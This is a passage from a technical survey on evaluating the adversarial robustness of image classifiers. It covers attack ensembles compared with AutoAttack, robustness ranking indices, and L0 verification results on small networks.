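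A 2025 summary of the results, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as attacks that did consistently well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD needed more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

Results depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. *Evaluating the Evaluators* says that these differences often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations crashed, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors. A paper that reports norms from Auto-PGD without naming the library and settings therefore omits details that can affect the results more than the choice of attack.

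### Ensembles with a limited number of queries

AttackBench scores each attack separately, but one attack can succeed where another fails. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published ensembles of attacks designed to get as close as possible to the frontier with a limited number of queries. They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm.

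The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks. All of them had targeted runs, and most also had extra runs from five random starting points. The team first recorded how each attack's norms fell as it used up to 1,000 queries per run. They then divided the queries among the attacks, each time choosing the addition that raised the average AOI most per added query. This method gives many queries to strong attacks and stops adding them to attacks that have little left to contribute, so some attacks received only 100 or 200. The team saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble continues the runs of the smaller one.

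They chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the choices weren't specific to the first 17. The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The last two columns count the models on which the largest ensemble did at least as well.

| Norm | Mean AOI, 4,000 queries | Mean AOI, 12,000 queries | At least AutoAttack's AOI | At least as strong at the usual budget |
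|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

For L0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the index at 12,000 queries was between 98.1% and 99.8%.

The AOI comparison slightly favours the ensembles, because AutoAttack's curve consists of straight lines between ten measured points. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Comparing at a single budget avoids this problem but gives AutoAttack the advantage of searching at exactly that budget.

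At the usual L2 budgets, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered the test models' accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack had missed errors on almost 5% of the images. For L-infinity, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the ensemble did. Researchers have tuned attacks for L-infinity more than for any other norm, and the team suggests this is why extra queries helped least there.

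Query counts are harder to compare. AutoAttack stops on an image once it has fooled the model, so at the usual perturbation budgets it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the test models. The largest ensemble always has 12,000 queries per image, but these give the whole curve. With 4,000 queries, the L2 ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual perturbation budget.

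### Ranking the models

The same study ranks the models with a Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest norm that the ensemble needed on any of the models. These norms form the defence frontier, which is the robustness curve of a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on each image. A model's DOI is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier.

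The two ten-input models from the section on distributions get the same score on the index, even though model A is much safer against small perturbations. If we match their sorted norms input by input, the frontier has a mean norm of 0.58, so both models score 0.5/0.58, or 86%.

The ranking also depends heavily on the norm. The table gives the positions of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, measured with 12,000 queries.

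| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 attacks | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| L1 attacks | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| L2 attacks | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| L-infinity attacks | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |

Within a single norm, models often rank differently at different budgets. When the team ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places across the L-infinity budgets.

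Some of these changes in rank are between models that are almost equally robust. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a difference of 16 images out of 1,000 can move a model four places. The changes are good evidence that a model's position in a single-budget table means little, but they don't show that the curves are far apart.

The DOI rankings hardly changed with the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000.

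### Why more queries can only lower a curve

An ensemble keeps the smallest norm it has found for each image, so further queries can only lower that norm or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the robustness curve at every budget.

This makes it possible to reject a new defence early. Suppose we have tested an established model with 12,000 queries per image and a new one with 4,000. If the new model's curve is already below the established model's at every budget, another 8,000 queries can only lower it further. In an example from Scionis and colleagues' pool, the L-infinity curve of a network trained on three norms at once was already below the top-ranked model's after 4,000 queries. Stopping there saves two thirds of the queries.

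Accepting a defence early isn't safe, because a curve that is higher after 4,000 queries may fall below the other one later. Rejecting a defence early gives the same result as the full test, but that result can still be wrong, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound. If that model masks its gradients, its true curve could be far below the new model's, and we would have rejected the better model.

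The DOI doesn't follow the same rule, because extra queries shrink the frontier's area as well as the model's. In L0, the DOI of the network trained on three norms rose from 60.8% to 64.6% between 4,000 and 12,000 queries because the frontier's area shrank proportionally more than the network's.

### When the whole pool fails

If every attack in a pool gets stuck in the same way, they all return similar norms and score close to 100%, so the index can't reveal a failure they share. Such failures are possible, since AutoAttack and a thousand PGD restarts both missed most of the errors in the networks with planted errors.

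Scionis and colleagues say that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it can't fairly test a defence that masks its gradients or includes steps that have no gradient. AutoAttack is the safer choice for such a model because it includes a gradient-free attack called Square, although it tests only one perturbation budget. The team's method needs only a norm for each image, so others could add gradient-free attacks to the pool if they found a fair way to count queries.

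### What verifiers can check in L0

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on which attacks were tried, but in L0 a verifier has to cover a huge number of cases. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any value. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that handles many of these sets together.

The program first computes a linear function that never lies above the network's margin. For a linear function, the five most harmful pixels are the five with the largest individual effects, so the program can find the worst case by sorting, as in the L0 formula for linear classifiers. If the function is still positive in the worst case, the image is safe for every set of five pixels. Otherwise, the approximation may be too loose, so the program divides the sets into groups, for example by requiring that a certain pixel is among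 the five, and computes a tighter bound for each group. If the bound still fails for a single set of pixels, the program calls an exact solver.

Before verifying, the team ran σ-zero to find images with known errors. The table combines their results for 11 small networks that classify digits or clothing, with a 30-minute time limit per image. The percentages are out of about 1,060 correctly classified cases.

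| Pixels that may change | σ-zero found an error | Proved safe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 5 | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| 6 | 39% | 35% | 26% |

The first row also tests σ-zero. The verifier proved every remaining image safe, so σ-zero missed no errors of three pixels or fewer on these networks. At four pixels, it could have missed errors on at most ten images. From five pixels on, the unresolved cases mean it could have missed more, although the verifier may itself have found errors for some of them.

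Among the 740 images with no known error at five pixels, Deng and colleagues proved 641 safe, compared with 375 for the best previous verifier under the same time limit.

There is much less evidence for colour images. The team tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten images, allowing three pixels to change. Five images had no known error, and the program proved four of them safe. The team couldn't use σ-zero's norms for this network because the program counts whole pixels, whereas σ-zero counts colour values separately. The team also allowed three pixels to change in ten images for their largest network, an MNIST classifier with about 35,000 neurons. It classified nine of the images correctly, and the program proved eight of those safe.

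Most robustness studies use far larger networks. σ-zero changed a median of five values on an ordinary ImageNet network. That is few enough for this kind of verification, but the network is too big, so the figure remains an upper bound.
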